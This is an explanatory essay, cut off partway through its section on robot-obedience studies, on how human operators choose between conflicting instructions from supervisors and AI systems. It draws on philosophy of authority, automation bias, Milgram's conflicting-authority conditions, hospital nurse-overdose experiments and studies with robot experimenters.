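# How human operators resolve conflicting instructions from supervisors and AI systems

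## The three parties and the kinds of authority they hold

People who run chemical plants, fly aircraft or treat patients take instructions from human superiors, and many now also take them from automated systems. The two sources usually agree. When they don't, the operator has to choose which to follow, sometimes within seconds. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and accident investigators have each studied parts of the question of what determines that choice and how an organisation can arrange its oversight so that the source entitled to decide prevails. An invented case helps show how these parts fit together.

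A technician on the night shift at a chemical plant looks after a cooling pump. The shift supervisor has ordered the pump kept running until morning because a batch in the reactor needs the cooling. An AI system that monitors the pump's temperature and vibration then displays an instruction to shut it down because a bearing is about to fail. The supervisor repeats the order to keep it running.

The technician is the operator, the person who receives instructions and carries out the action. The supervisor is the person the organisation has put in charge of the operator for this task. The supervisor belongs to a chain of command, the ranked series of people through whom orders reach the operator. The AI system is not part of that chain unless someone has given it a place there. The operator faces split authority when the supervisor and the AI system both appear entitled to direct the operator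 and their instructions are incompatible.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment in which a standing superior and an AI give an operator opposing commands at the same time. The evidence comes from similar situations, and how similar each one is depends largely on what kind of authority each party held.

### Command and advice

The supervisor's order and the text on the screen are both in the imperative, but grammar does little to show whether each is a command or advice. Someone who gives a command claims to settle what the operator does, while someone who gives advice only offers a reason for doing it. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, the philosopher Owens defines commanding more strictly, as communicating the intention to put someone under an obligation by that very communication. A bank robber who demands money isn't commanding in this sense, since the robber claims no right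 to oblige anyone and merely backs a request with a threat. Nor is a doctor who recommends tablets. The patient may have an obligation to take them, perhaps because of a promise to an insurance company, but the doctor did not create it by declaring it.

By this test the supervisor has issued a command, and the monitoring system, taken by itself, has produced something closer to the doctor's recommendation. Himma, in *The Nature of Authority*, holds that authoritative directives come from personal, rationally competent beings, which seems to rule out present AI systems issuing commands in their own right. They could still relay someone else's command. If the plant's manual obliges technicians to act on every shutdown instruction, the obligation comes from the people who issued the manual. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls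 human-AI relationships "layered" because the company that provides the system shapes its interactions with the user. The paper also treats as unsettled how far workplace norms, which let a boss give an employee orders but not the reverse, apply to an AI in a similar role. A technician who traced the shutdown instruction to its source might find a maintenance engineer, a vendor's default threshold, or no one in particular.

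The difference matters because it affects who answers for the result. Owens argues that when an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the soldier who obeys can refer any complaint to the officer, who has taken on the responsibility. Someone who merely grants a friend's request shares responsibility with the friend and cannot pass it on. So a technician who keeps the pump running under orders can point to the supervisor if the bearing seizes, while one who shuts it down on the system's advice is responsible for that decision. This gives the technician a reason to follow the supervisor that does not depend on the bearing's condition. But Owens is describing who should be held responsible, and in a real plant someone else may get the blame.

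Commands have limits too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that most theorists think a legitimate directive binds because of its source, regardless of its content. The philosopher Joseph Raz added that it displaces some of the subordinate's own reasons instead of competing with them. On this view, a supervisor's order displaces the technician's opinion that the standby pump uses less power, but it may not displace a warning that a failing bearing could start a fire. The AI's output can therefore defeat the order without being an order itself, by providing evidence that the supervisor has gone beyond what a supervisor may require.

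### In authority and an authority

The supervisor is *in* authority, with a right to direct, while the monitoring system, if it works well, is *an* authority on bearings. These terms come from R. S. Peters's *Ethics and Education* (1966), which de Castell (1982) quotes and disputes in *Epistemic Authority, Institutional Power, and Curricular Knowledge*. Peters thought teachers were both, because schools put them in authority over pupils and they were authorities on their subjects. De Castell replied that a teacher who knows physics often ends up teaching English, and that where the knowledge doesn't match the subject, only institutional power remains. The same mismatch can arise with the supervisor or the AI. The supervisor's experience may be on the packaging line, and the plant may have validated the AI on a different make of pump.

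Legitimate authority belongs to the person or rule that the law or the organisation entitles to decide, whether or not the decision is correct. Expert authority is influence that comes from being believed to know better, and it carries no right to command. Neither implies the other. Dagger (2018), in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, points out that people come into positions of authority by inheritance, election or random selection, none of which requires much expertise.

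The words "believed to" matter in the definition of expert authority, since people can grant it to a source that hasn't earned it. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people use calculators and clocks as tools without usually regarding them as authorities, but they do treat AI text as authoritative, including the explanation that accompanies an answer. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports that users range from those who use AI as a tool to those who defer to it almost completely. One study it cites found that users in India often took AI judgments to be correct and safe whatever the stakes. A technician might well give more weight to a pump monitor that prints a paragraph of reasons than to an equally accurate red lamp.

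Rank and knowledge are only two of the ways to influence an operator. *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) lists five bases of influence: reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise, and referent power, which is the influence of someone a person identifies with. The supervisor can approve overtime, write up a disobedient technician and invoke the right to direct, and may also be well liked. The monitoring system has mainly expertise, though it gains some coercive power if management audits the alarms that operators ignore.

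Holding the right to decide is also different from deciding. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right formal authority and the effective control real authority. In their model a superior who lacks information approves the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. If the superior is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's proposal therefore goes through with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put the monitoring system in the subordinate's place: a supervisor who properly investigates one alarm in five, beside a system with a usable diagnosis nine times in ten, leaves 72 per cent of the decisions to the system. Overload and urgency both lower *E*, and a night shift can supply plenty of each. (The subordinate in the model also has private interests to pursue. A pump monitor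 needn't have any, so it is mainly the part about information that carries over.)

### Three forms of conflict

In this case, the AI contradicts the supervisor, and the operator has no precedence rule, a rule fixed in advance for which source to follow when two conflict. Without one, the operator can escalate by passing the conflict to a third person or body with authority over both sides, though the bearing may fail before the conflict is resolved. *Alert of the Second Decision-maker* (Wen, 2023) examines disagreements between human operators and control systems in process plants, and tentatively favours something like escalation. Wen thinks that AI has no value judgment and so should not rank above humans, and that a human from outside the human-AI system might adjudicate.

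Wen's formulas also make it clear why the mere fact of disagreement is so little help. Let *x*<sub>A</sub> be the value the control system observes and *x*<sub>H</sub> the value the human observes. If both would otherwise observe the same normal value, the difference between them is

*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>H</sub> = *f*<sub>S</sub> + *f*<sub>C</sub> − *f*<sub>H</sub> − *f*<sub>I</sub>

where the terms on the right stand for sensor fault, cyberattack, human error and sabotage. Say the monitor shows 95 °C at the bearing and the technician's handheld thermometer shows 70 °C. The gap of 25 degrees is proof that something is wrong and no guide to which term produced it. Equal errors on both sides would leave no gap at all. Wen adds that the parties can agree on the reading and still differ over what it means, or over what to do. A supervisor may accept the 95 °C and want the batch finished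 anyway. No further measurement will settle that, because what remains is a question of who gets to weigh a batch against a pump.

A different problem arises when the supervisor backs the AI against the operator's own judgment. Suppose the supervisor orders a technician to do whatever the screen shows, but the technician has just measured the bearing housing, found it cool, and thinks a sensor has drifted. Nobody disputes who is entitled to decide. A rule about whether the supervisor or the AI takes precedence doesn't help, because the two agree, and an appeal to the supervisor goes back to a party to the dispute. The technician needs permission to override the AI, meaning to decide to act against its output, or at least a way to object that reaches somebody else. Otherwise a faulty output carries the supervisor's authority. This form of conflict is the closest to the ordinary set-up of Stanley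 Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, whose main measure was the obedience rate, the share of participants who carried out the orders to the end.

Finally, a standing rule may already give the AI priority over the supervisor. The manual requires a technician who sees a shutdown instruction to shut down, whatever anyone on the shift says. The supervisor on the radio then has no right to decide, and a technician who follows the screen is obeying the organisation. Aviation gives the same priority to resolution advisories, which are instructions to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed that an onboard collision-avoidance system issues to pilots. The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen is the standard example of what can happen when a crew follows a controller instead. The plant gains nothing by writing another rule in such a case, but it has to make sure that supervisors know the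 existing one applies to them and that technicians will follow it even when a supervisor they know tells them not to. It also has to specify what happens when the sensor is plainly broken.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an algorithm's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Both are errors in judging reliability, so they are easy to misdiagnose from behaviour alone. A technician who keeps the pump running under orders may be convinced that the AI is right about the bearing, and so not be showing algorithm aversion. A technician who shuts it down because the manual requires it may have a low opinion of the AI.

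Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, tries to say how much trust is warranted. One position, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the output of a reliable system should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing in a less reliable judgment only lowers accuracy. Lange rejects this, partly because opaque systems don't hesitate or show doubt the way a struggling human expert might, so that users have trouble noticing when deference has gone wrong. The alternative is to defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, and to withhold or revisit that deference in four circumstances:

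- the question lies outside the system's validated domain
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider

In the pump example, the supervisor's disagreement counts under Lange's test only if the supervisor is about as reliable on bearings as the monitor. Rank makes no difference to this. A supervisor would have relevant evidence if they knew that fitters had replaced the bearing that afternoon and that new bearings of this type vibrate for a few hours. But Lange's test only covers what to believe, so the technician could apply it correctly, conclude that the bearing is failing, and still not know whose instruction to follow.

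### The legitimate source and the correct source

An organisation may want technicians to follow the legitimate source or the correct one, and a policy that achieves one aim can fail badly at the other. Suppose the supervisor and the monitor disagree about a shutdown ten times in a year, no rule gives the monitor priority, and later inspections find that the monitor was right seven times. Technicians who always followed the supervisor would follow the legitimate source every time but make the correct decision only three times. If they always followed the monitor, they would make seven correct decisions without ever following the legitimate source.

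Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from knowing best to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Raz's theory gives expertise more weight. On his account, the normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them if they treated the other's directives as authoritative. Taken at face value, that might let a sufficiently accurate monitor direct the technician. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz offers reasons of the wrong kind for authority. A good record would make the technician wise to heed the monitor, but it wouldn't give anyone standing to demand it. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise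 isn't available. Expertise about bearings is easier to establish because the plant can count how many fail.

Estlund's own model is the jury. A properly conducted verdict binds, within limits, even when it is wrong, and a jailer who frees a convict because he privately believes the convict is innocent acts wrongly. But a verdict would not bind if trials had no tendency to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. In the plant, likewise, the supervisor's right to decide survives particular mistakes, though it would be hard to defend if the supervisor did no better than chance. A more practical argument for legitimacy is that the technician can find out at ten past two who is entitled to decide, but can't learn who was correct until the inspection afterwards.

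The organisation can change in advance who is entitled to decide. It might give the monitor priority on imminent bearing failure, where its record is good, and leave the supervisor to decide whether a batch is worth some wear on the pump. It would have to consider the consequences of errors as well as how often the monitor is right, since a needless shutdown may spoil a batch while a missed failure may start a fire. Such a rule brings the two aims closer together without merging them. If the monitor's record held, it would still be wrong in three disputes out of ten, and a technician who followed it into a needless shutdown would have complied with the plant's rule.

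## Obedience experiments in which authorities disagree

The psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on obedience at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. In their most famous form, a single authority tells a volunteer to give someone electric shocks. In a few less famous conditions, two people told the volunteer opposite things. Those conditions are about as close as laboratory work has come to split authority, but both authorities were humans whom the volunteer had met only minutes before and would not have to face at work the next day.

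### The standard session

*Obedience to Authority* (Milgram, 1974) describes the usual procedure. The participant arrives for what he or she thinks is a study of memory. A rigged draw makes the participant the "teacher" and an actor the "learner". The experimenter straps the learner into a chair in another room and seats the teacher at a machine with thirty switches, running from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The teacher reads out word pairs, tests the learner on them and gives a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time.

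The learner receives no shocks and follows a script. He grunts at 75 volts, demands to be let out at 150, screams at 285 and eventually stops responding. If the teacher hesitates, the experimenter works through four prods, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." The session ends if the teacher still refuses after the fourth. Teachers who reach 450 volts count as obedient. In the version where the teacher could hear the learner's protests, 25 of 40 obeyed, as did 26 of 40 in a later version where the learner also had a heart condition.

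The conditions are numbered inconsistently, which causes some confusion. Gibson (2019) explains in *The Obedience Experiments* that Milgram's archive appears to number them in the order he ran them, while his 1974 book groups them by theme. The book's Experiment 14, for example, is condition 12 in the archive.

### When the orders conflicted

Experiment 15 had two experimenters of about the same age and height, who wore matching coats and took turns reading the instructions. At 150 volts, when the learner first protested strongly, one told the participant to continue and the other said they had to stop. Both kept addressing the participant rather than arguing with each other. Of the 20 participants, one had already stopped, 18 stopped at the disagreement, and one stopped a step later. "I wish you two would make up your minds," one man told them. Some participants tried repeatedly to find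 out which experimenter was senior.

Experiment 16 again used two matched experimenters. After a telephone call reporting that the other volunteer had cancelled, they flipped a coin to decide which of them would fill in, and the loser became the learner. At 150 volts the learner demanded to be let out, but his colleague at the desk insisted on continuing. Thirteen of the 20 participants went on to 450 volts. Six of the other seven stopped when the learner demanded his release.

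In Experiment 14, the person urging the participant to continue had no authority. An actor playing a nervous volunteer agreed to take shocks only if he could first see the experimenter take them. The experimenter got into the chair and, at 150 volts, told the participant to stop. The actor objected that the experimenter had promised to go through the whole procedure. All 20 participants stopped at once, and many ran into the next room to unstrap the experimenter.

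Experiment 12 reversed the usual demands. The learner cried out in pain but wanted to carry on, because a friend had finished the study and he thought it would be unmanly to stop. The experimenter forbade any more shocks, and again all 20 participants stopped.

Milgram also tried leaving an ordinary man in charge. In Experiment 13 the experimenter left the room without having said which shocks to give, and a man who appeared to be another volunteer announced that they should go up one step per mistake. Sixteen of 20 participants eventually refused. When they did, the supposed volunteer took over the switches himself, and five of the sixteen used physical force against him or the machine. One threw him into a corner of the laboratory. Participants who defied the experimenter in other conditions nearly always stayed polite.

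| Experiment | Who said to continue | Who said to stop | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Experimenter | Learner | 25 of 40 |
| 12 | Learner | Experimenter | 0 of 20 |
| 13 | Apparent volunteer | Learner | 4 of 20 |
| 14 | Apparent volunteer | Experimenter in the learner's chair | 0 of 20 |
| 15 | One experimenter | Other experimenter, and the learner | 0 of 20 |
| 16 | Experimenter at the desk | Experimenter in the learner's chair | 13 of 20 |

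### The search for the higher rank

Milgram argues that people in a hierarchy take direction from the highest-ranking person available, and use whatever clues they can find to identify that person. In his account, even a tiny difference in rank gives one authority complete control, with no compromise between the two. He compares this to adding a pebble to a balanced seesaw. If participants can't find any difference, they have no coherent command to carry out, so they stop.

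On this account, the coin toss in Experiment 16 decided which experimenter participants obeyed, because the one sent to the victim's chair lost his authority while the other kept his place at the desk. Participants in Experiment 15 had no such clue about whom to obey. The explanation is part of Milgram's wider theory of the "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible for what they do.

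If Milgram is right, a technician given conflicting instructions by a supervisor and a monitoring system would look for signs of which one outranks the other. A small sign, such as a notice from the plant manager beside the screen, might be enough to decide it.

The pattern in the table fits this quite well. In both Experiment 14 and Experiment 16, an experimenter sat in the chair and asked to be released at 150 volts. Nobody followed an ordinary man who wanted to continue, but 13 of 20 people followed a fellow experimenter who did. Whether the experimenter in the chair kept his authority therefore depended on who was giving the opposing order, not on the chair alone.

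The results of Experiment 16 don't clearly show that a small difference in rank decides whom people obey. If it did, nearly everyone should have followed the experimenter at the desk, but seven of the 20 participants didn't. Milgram argues that the experimenter in the chair had become an ordinary victim, whose protests stop about a third of participants anyway. The result is consistent with that explanation, but 13 out of 20 is also consistent with a true obedience rate anywhere between about 41 and 85 per cent. The man's former rank may have had no effect, or it may have led a few more participants to stop than would have stopped for an ordinary victim.

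There is also a problem with the zero in Experiment 15. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked Milgram's handwritten data sheets and treat this condition as having two parts. They report that 4 of the 20 participants reached 450 volts in part B. They use that figure because part A ended at 150 volts, so it didn't give every participant the opportunity to defy the experimenter. If so, the design itself may have produced much of the sudden stop that Milgram describes. (It doesn't fit perfectly, since Milgram has one participant going a step beyond the disagreement.)

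Neither Milgram's account of the experiment nor *Meta-Milgram* explains what happened in part B. One guess is that the experimenter who wanted to stop gave way or left, and the session resumed. If so, the four people who continued did so after the dispute had ended, which doesn't show that they would have obeyed while it was going on. Even so, 4 of 20 is a far smaller share than the 25 of 40 in the ordinary version. The safer reading of Experiment 15 is that disagreement between authorities greatly reduced obedience, though nobody knows whether it would have eliminated obedience entirely.

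### Permission to stop

A more serious difficulty is that participants probably wanted to be told to stop. In Experiment 15, the second experimenter's order to stop also matched the pleas of the learner, who was begging to be let out. In Experiment 11, where participants chose the shock levels themselves, 95 per cent stayed below 150 volts throughout and one in 40 tried the 450-volt switch.

Milgram's explanation for what happened when the experimenters disagreed is that participants couldn't tell who was in charge and therefore couldn't act. Another is that participants who already wanted to stop had just been given permission by someone entitled to give it. To separate the two, an experimenter would need a task that participants want to continue while one authority tells them to stop, or a task in which stopping is as bad as continuing. Milgram reports no such condition. Even in Experiment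 12, where the learner wanted more shocks, participants could hear that he was in pain, and there is no sign that they wanted to continue.

Milgram's two experimenters began to disagree at 150 volts, which is also when the learner first asked to be released. Packer (2008), in *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed eight of the experiments and found that disobedience was most likely at 150 volts in every one. Some of the 18 people who stopped at that point would presumably have stopped even if the experimenters had agreed.

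In the ordinary version with audible protests, 15 of 40 participants stopped at some point in the session. At that rate, seven or eight people out of 20 would have stopped. In Experiment 15, 19 had stopped by the time the experimenters disagreed. The second experimenter therefore seems to have made a difference to at least eleven people, if part A left them free to continue. It is unclear whether he did so by making them unsure who was in charge or by giving them a way out.

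In Milgram's group experiments, peers had a large effect on participants when they supported stopping and very little when they supported going on. In Experiment 17, the participant worked alongside two other teachers, both actors, one of whom refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210. Only 4 of 40 participants obeyed to the end. The actors had no rank, which fits poorly with Milgram's claim that people respond to signals from above and ignore the rest. When fellow teachers instead pressed the participant to obey, 29 of 40 went to the end, hardly more than in the ordinary version.

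In another condition, a professor of Old Testament showed how a participant can use such a voice. He told the experimenter that if the learner didn't want to continue, "I'm taking orders from him." Milgram thought the professor had transferred his obedience to a new authority. Gibson prefers to treat the remark as an argument for getting out of the room, whatever the professor was thinking. A technician who is already uneasy about the pump could use a shutdown instruction in the same way, but the instruction might have little effect on a colleague who wants to finish the batch.

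Still, permission to stop doesn't explain everything participants did in Experiment 15. Anyone who only needed an excuse had one as soon as the first experimenter said they would have to stop, but some participants kept asking who was the boss. They may have been stalling, or they may have found it uncomfortable to leave without knowing. Either way, they could safely do nothing while they asked, unlike a pilot on a collision course.

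### What changed obedience across the conditions

Most of Milgram's conditions had only 20 or 40 participants, so comparisons between any two of them are unreliable. Haslam and colleagues therefore pooled 21 conditions with 740 participants, 323 of whom (43.6 per cent) obeyed. They left out Experiments 12 and 14 because anyone who reached 450 volts in those would have been disobeying the experimenter. They coded each condition for 14 features and used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the others constant.

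In a logistic regression the features add up to the logarithm of the odds. If *p* is the probability that a participant obeys, then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

where each *x* is 1 if the condition has the feature and 0 if it doesn't (the physical closeness of the learner ran from 0 to 3). A coefficient of −2.01 therefore multiplies the odds of obedience by *e*<sup>−2.01</sup>, or about 0.13. Five of the estimates bear on conflicts between sources. The last column works out what each would do to an obedience rate of 60 per cent.

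| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody instructs the teacher to raise the shocks | −2.79 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Fellow teachers refuse | −2.49 | 0.08 | 11% |
| Experimenters give inconsistent instructions | −2.01 | 0.13 | 17% |
| Experimenter leaves the room | −1.14 | 0.32 | 32% |
| A peer takes over the experimenter's role | +1.37 | 3.94 | 86% |

The estimate for inconsistency comes entirely from the 20 participants in the two-experimenter condition, specifically from the unexplained part B, so it supports Milgram less strongly than it appears to. If Haslam and colleagues had used Milgram's published figure of 0 out of 20, the coefficient would have had no finite value, because no finite coefficient can reduce the odds to zero. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size depends on a procedure that nobody has described.

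Directiveness had the strongest effect. Participants rarely went to 450 volts unless someone explicitly told them to keep increasing the shocks, even when fellow teachers pressured them to continue. This suggests that people are much more likely to follow a specific instruction than a general statement of aims. A supervisor who says "use your judgement, but we do need that batch" might have less influence than an on-screen instruction to shut down pump 3.

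The last row of the table appears to show that people obeyed an illegitimate authority more than a legitimate one. This surprised Haslam and colleagues, who warn that the result may be unreliable. Without the statistical controls, the difference was small and went the other way (38 per cent against 44), and could easily have been due to chance.

The estimate is based on two conditions. In archive condition 17, the departing experimenter gave an apparent volunteer the authority to choose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 participants obeyed to the end. In archive condition 22 (Experiment 13 in the book), the volunteer had no such authority, and 4 of 20 obeyed to the end. Both are also coded as conditions in which the experimenter left the room. In the regression, that coding alone would lower the expected rate in condition 17 to about 30 per cent. The actual rate was 55 per cent, and the difference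 counts as an effect of illegitimacy in the model.

But it is doubtful that the volunteer in condition 17 lacked legitimate authority, because the experimenter had just given him the right to decide. If he had it, the two conditions support the importance of legitimacy, since 11 of 20 people followed a peer with delegated authority and 4 of 20 followed one without it. Haslam and colleagues instead attribute the low figure to the lack of a directive instruction. That fits the experimenter's silence about shock levels, but Milgram describes the volunteer as insistent throughout. With 20 people in each condition, the difference is only suggestive. The comparison would be worth repeating with an AI system, since a supervisor can delegate a decision to one as easily as to a colleague.

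The institution's prestige affected obedience less than Milgram's readers tend to assume. He repeated the experiment in a dingy office in industrial Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 participants obeyed. The regression showed no significant effect of the setting.

### Whether the authority is in the room

In Experiment 7 the experimenter explained the task, left a telephone number and went away. Nine of 40 participants obeyed to the end. One of them was a water inspector whom Milgram calls Pasqual Gino. He rang several times to report that the learner was complaining and, later, had gone silent. Each time the experimenter told him to go on. Gino said afterwards that he wouldn't have been nervous if the experimenter had been there. Alone with the learner, he felt he would be responsible if the man passed out.

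Milgram also ran a version, missing from the 1974 book, in which the absent experimenter left recorded instructions. Fifteen of 40 participants obeyed, more than with the telephone alone, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Haslam and colleagues treat the two versions as the same for their purposes. A recording differs greatly from an AI system that responds to what is happening, and this one carried the orders of a human whom the participant had met.

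In more recent work in Poland, Dolinski and Grzyb (2024) separately varied whether the experimenter and the learner were in the same room as the participant. They tested 20 women and 20 men in each of the four combinations. Having the experimenter in the room increased obedience, and having the learner there reduced it.

Dolinski and Grzyb think that participants are trying to avoid both hurting the learner and harming the experimenter, and that whoever is physically present is harder to harm. Rank plays no part in this explanation. If it is right, operators would be more likely to obey a supervisor in the control room than one on the radio. They would presumably be more likely to obey either supervisor than a pump-monitoring system, because few technicians would worry about letting the system down. The Polish study did not include a machine, but experiments with robots in the experimenter's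 role test part of this idea.

### What kind of authority the experimenter had

Milgram writes as though participants obeyed because of the experimenter's position in a hierarchy. That is still an open question, and Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, puts the nature of the experimenter's authority first among the issues to settle. The experimenter was in authority because he ran the session, but he was also apparently an authority on electric shocks and their effects on people.

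Some participants cared about expertise. Gino reasoned that Yale knew what it was doing and that the professor knew better than he did. Another participant, Jan Rensaleer, was an electrical engineer. When the experimenter assured him that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage, he replied that he knew from experience what shocks were like, and he refused to go on. Because the experimenter always had both kinds of authority, the experiments can't show which one people were obeying. The answer would matter a great deal in the pump case, where the two are separate.

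In Scientific American's *Culture of Shock*, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam offer a rival account. They argue that people carry out an authority's wishes when they identify with that person and with the purpose being served, rather than out of obedience to rank or expertise. (The Haslam of *Meta-Milgram* is Nick Haslam.) Milgram's participants had come to help with science, and on this view many of them continued because they thought the research was worthwhile, but agonised because they also felt a duty to the learner. Reicher and Haslam doubt that the agentic state could explain either the agonising or the huge variation between conditions. Milgram, however, attributed the variation to changes in the balance between the factors that tied people to the experimenter and the strain of hurting someone.

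Reicher and Haslam's most striking evidence comes from a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, in which every participant who heard the fourth prod, "you have no other choice", refused to go on. They point out that this is the only one of the four prods that is a direct order, and conclude that people stop following someone who starts giving them orders. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because an experimenter uses the fourth prod only on people who have already resisted the other three, and those people were the most likely to refuse whatever came next.

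This result is also consistent with the regression, where directiveness greatly increased obedience. The regression compared conditions in which someone told participants to raise the shocks with conditions in which participants chose the level themselves. The fourth prod adds no information about what to do and only tells participants that they have no choice. People may accept precise instructions from someone they are trying to help and still resent being told that they must obey.

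There is some quantitative support for identification. Haslam and colleagues describe an analysis by Reicher, Haslam and Smith (2012) of 15 of Milgram's conditions. Social psychologists and students rated how far a participant in each condition would probably identify with the experimenter and with the learner, and the analysis related those ratings to the obedience rates. But nobody asked Milgram's participants how far they identified with either person, and the social psychologists' ratings may have been influenced by his results, which are famous in their field.

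Identification with science plausibly explains Experiment 15. If participants were following science and its two representatives disagreed, appealing to science's purposes no longer favoured continuing, and participants could decide based on the learner's suffering. Identification less clearly explains why 13 of 20 participants in Experiment 16 sided with the experimenter at the desk, since the one in the chair represented science just as well. Perhaps the experimenter in the chair had become a subject of the research, leaving his colleague as its only representative, but this is close to Milgram's own explanation.

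### Whether participants believed it, and what they were told

These findings assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims about obedience* (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions. Most obedient participants said they had continued because they believed the learner wasn't really being harmed.

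Participants' later explanations may be excuses. A participant whom Milgram calls Elinor Rosenblum shook with distress during the session and begged the learner's forgiveness when she met him. Months later she wrote that her "mature and well-educated brain" had never believed the shocks were real. Another participant, Gino, said he had thought the learner was dead. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) reviews the ethical and methodological criticism and concludes that the experiments were highly unethical but remain valid.

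Disbelief could especially distort the comparison between the two-experimenter conditions. Participants in Experiment 16 might have reasoned that an experimenter would never strap himself to a dangerous machine, and so continued without guilt. But the experimenter sat in the same chair in Experiment 14, and nobody gave him another shock after he protested. Disbelief alone can't explain both results, though it may have raised the obedience rate in Experiment 16 somewhat.

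Another uncertainty is how consistently the experimenter behaved. Haslam and colleagues cite Gibson's and Perry's studies of the tape recordings, which found that he often departed from the published script and went beyond the four prods. Some participants in ordinary sessions therefore faced more pressure than others, and in sessions with two experimenters, one may also have pushed harder than the other. Milgram says that the one who wanted to stop seemed slightly softer in manner, so the two authorities were probably less equal than the design required.

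### Doctors' orders and written rules

Two experiments studied a different kind of conflict in real hospitals, where a doctor told a nurse to give a dose that a written rule prohibited. The rule had the better claim to legitimate authority, since a doctor has no right to order a dose that the hospital forbids, but the doctor had higher status than the nurse and expected an answer.

In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling, Brotzman and colleagues, 1966), an unfamiliar "Dr Smith" telephoned nurses on evening duty. He asked each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, the drug wasn't on the ward's approved list, and hospital policy didn't allow nurses to accept medication orders by telephone. The capsules were actually harmless. Twenty-one of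 22 nurses were on their way to give the dose when an observer stopped them. Of 12 other nurses who were asked what they would do in the same situation, ten said they would refuse.

Rank and Jacobson (1977), in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, ran a similar experiment and got almost the opposite result. Two of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. This time the drug was Valium, which the nurses knew well, and they were free to talk to colleagues first. The order came in the name of a doctor who worked at the hospital.

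Knowledge of the drug probably explains part of the difference. Nurses who had never heard of Astroten had only the label to weigh against the doctor's apparent confidence, and could suppose that he knew of some exception. They could judge a dose of Valium for themselves, much as the electrical engineer in Milgram's laboratory could judge the shocks. Consultation probably helped too, since a colleague who said the dose looked wrong would have acted like the rebellious teachers in Experiment 17. But Rank and Jacobson changed several things at once, and nurses may have become more willing to challenge doctors in the eleven years between the studies. The two studies can't show how much each change contributed.

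The case of a nurse who took part in Milgram's experiments suggests that a known procedure for objecting makes a difference. Karen Dontz told the interviewer that if a doctor ordered too high a dose, she could ask him three times whether he meant it, point out the problem, and then take it to her supervisor. She thought she had questioned a dose once in six years. Milgram remarks that she sounded as if she were reciting the hospital rulebook. In the laboratory she asked the experimenter several times whether she should go on, accepted his answers and gave every shock up to 450 volts. She said she had been more nervous there than on the ward because in the hospital she knew what rights she had.

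## Experiments in which a machine alone gives the orders

Milgram's participants took orders only from people. Since about 2013, researchers have put robots, animated characters and chatbots in the experimenter's place, usually with a human giving the same orders to a second group for comparison. No human contradicts the machine in these studies, so they measure how much authority it has when it is the only source of instructions. In about half of the comparisons, people obeyed the human more, and in the rest researchers detected no difference.

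### Tedious work under a robot

*Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reports an early study at the University of Manitoba. The researchers needed a task that people would want to quit, but without the distress of electric shocks, so they chose a boring one. Participants changed the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png by hand, supposedly to produce data for a machine-learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could leave at any time. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter worked through four prods modelled on Milgram's, ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." The session ended after 80 minutes, or earlier if the participant kept insisting on leaving.

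Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The others had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. *Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86 per cent of participants obeyed the human and 46 per cent obeyed the robot. Those figures would fit 12 people out of 14 and 6 out of 13, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, but they had kept renaming files.

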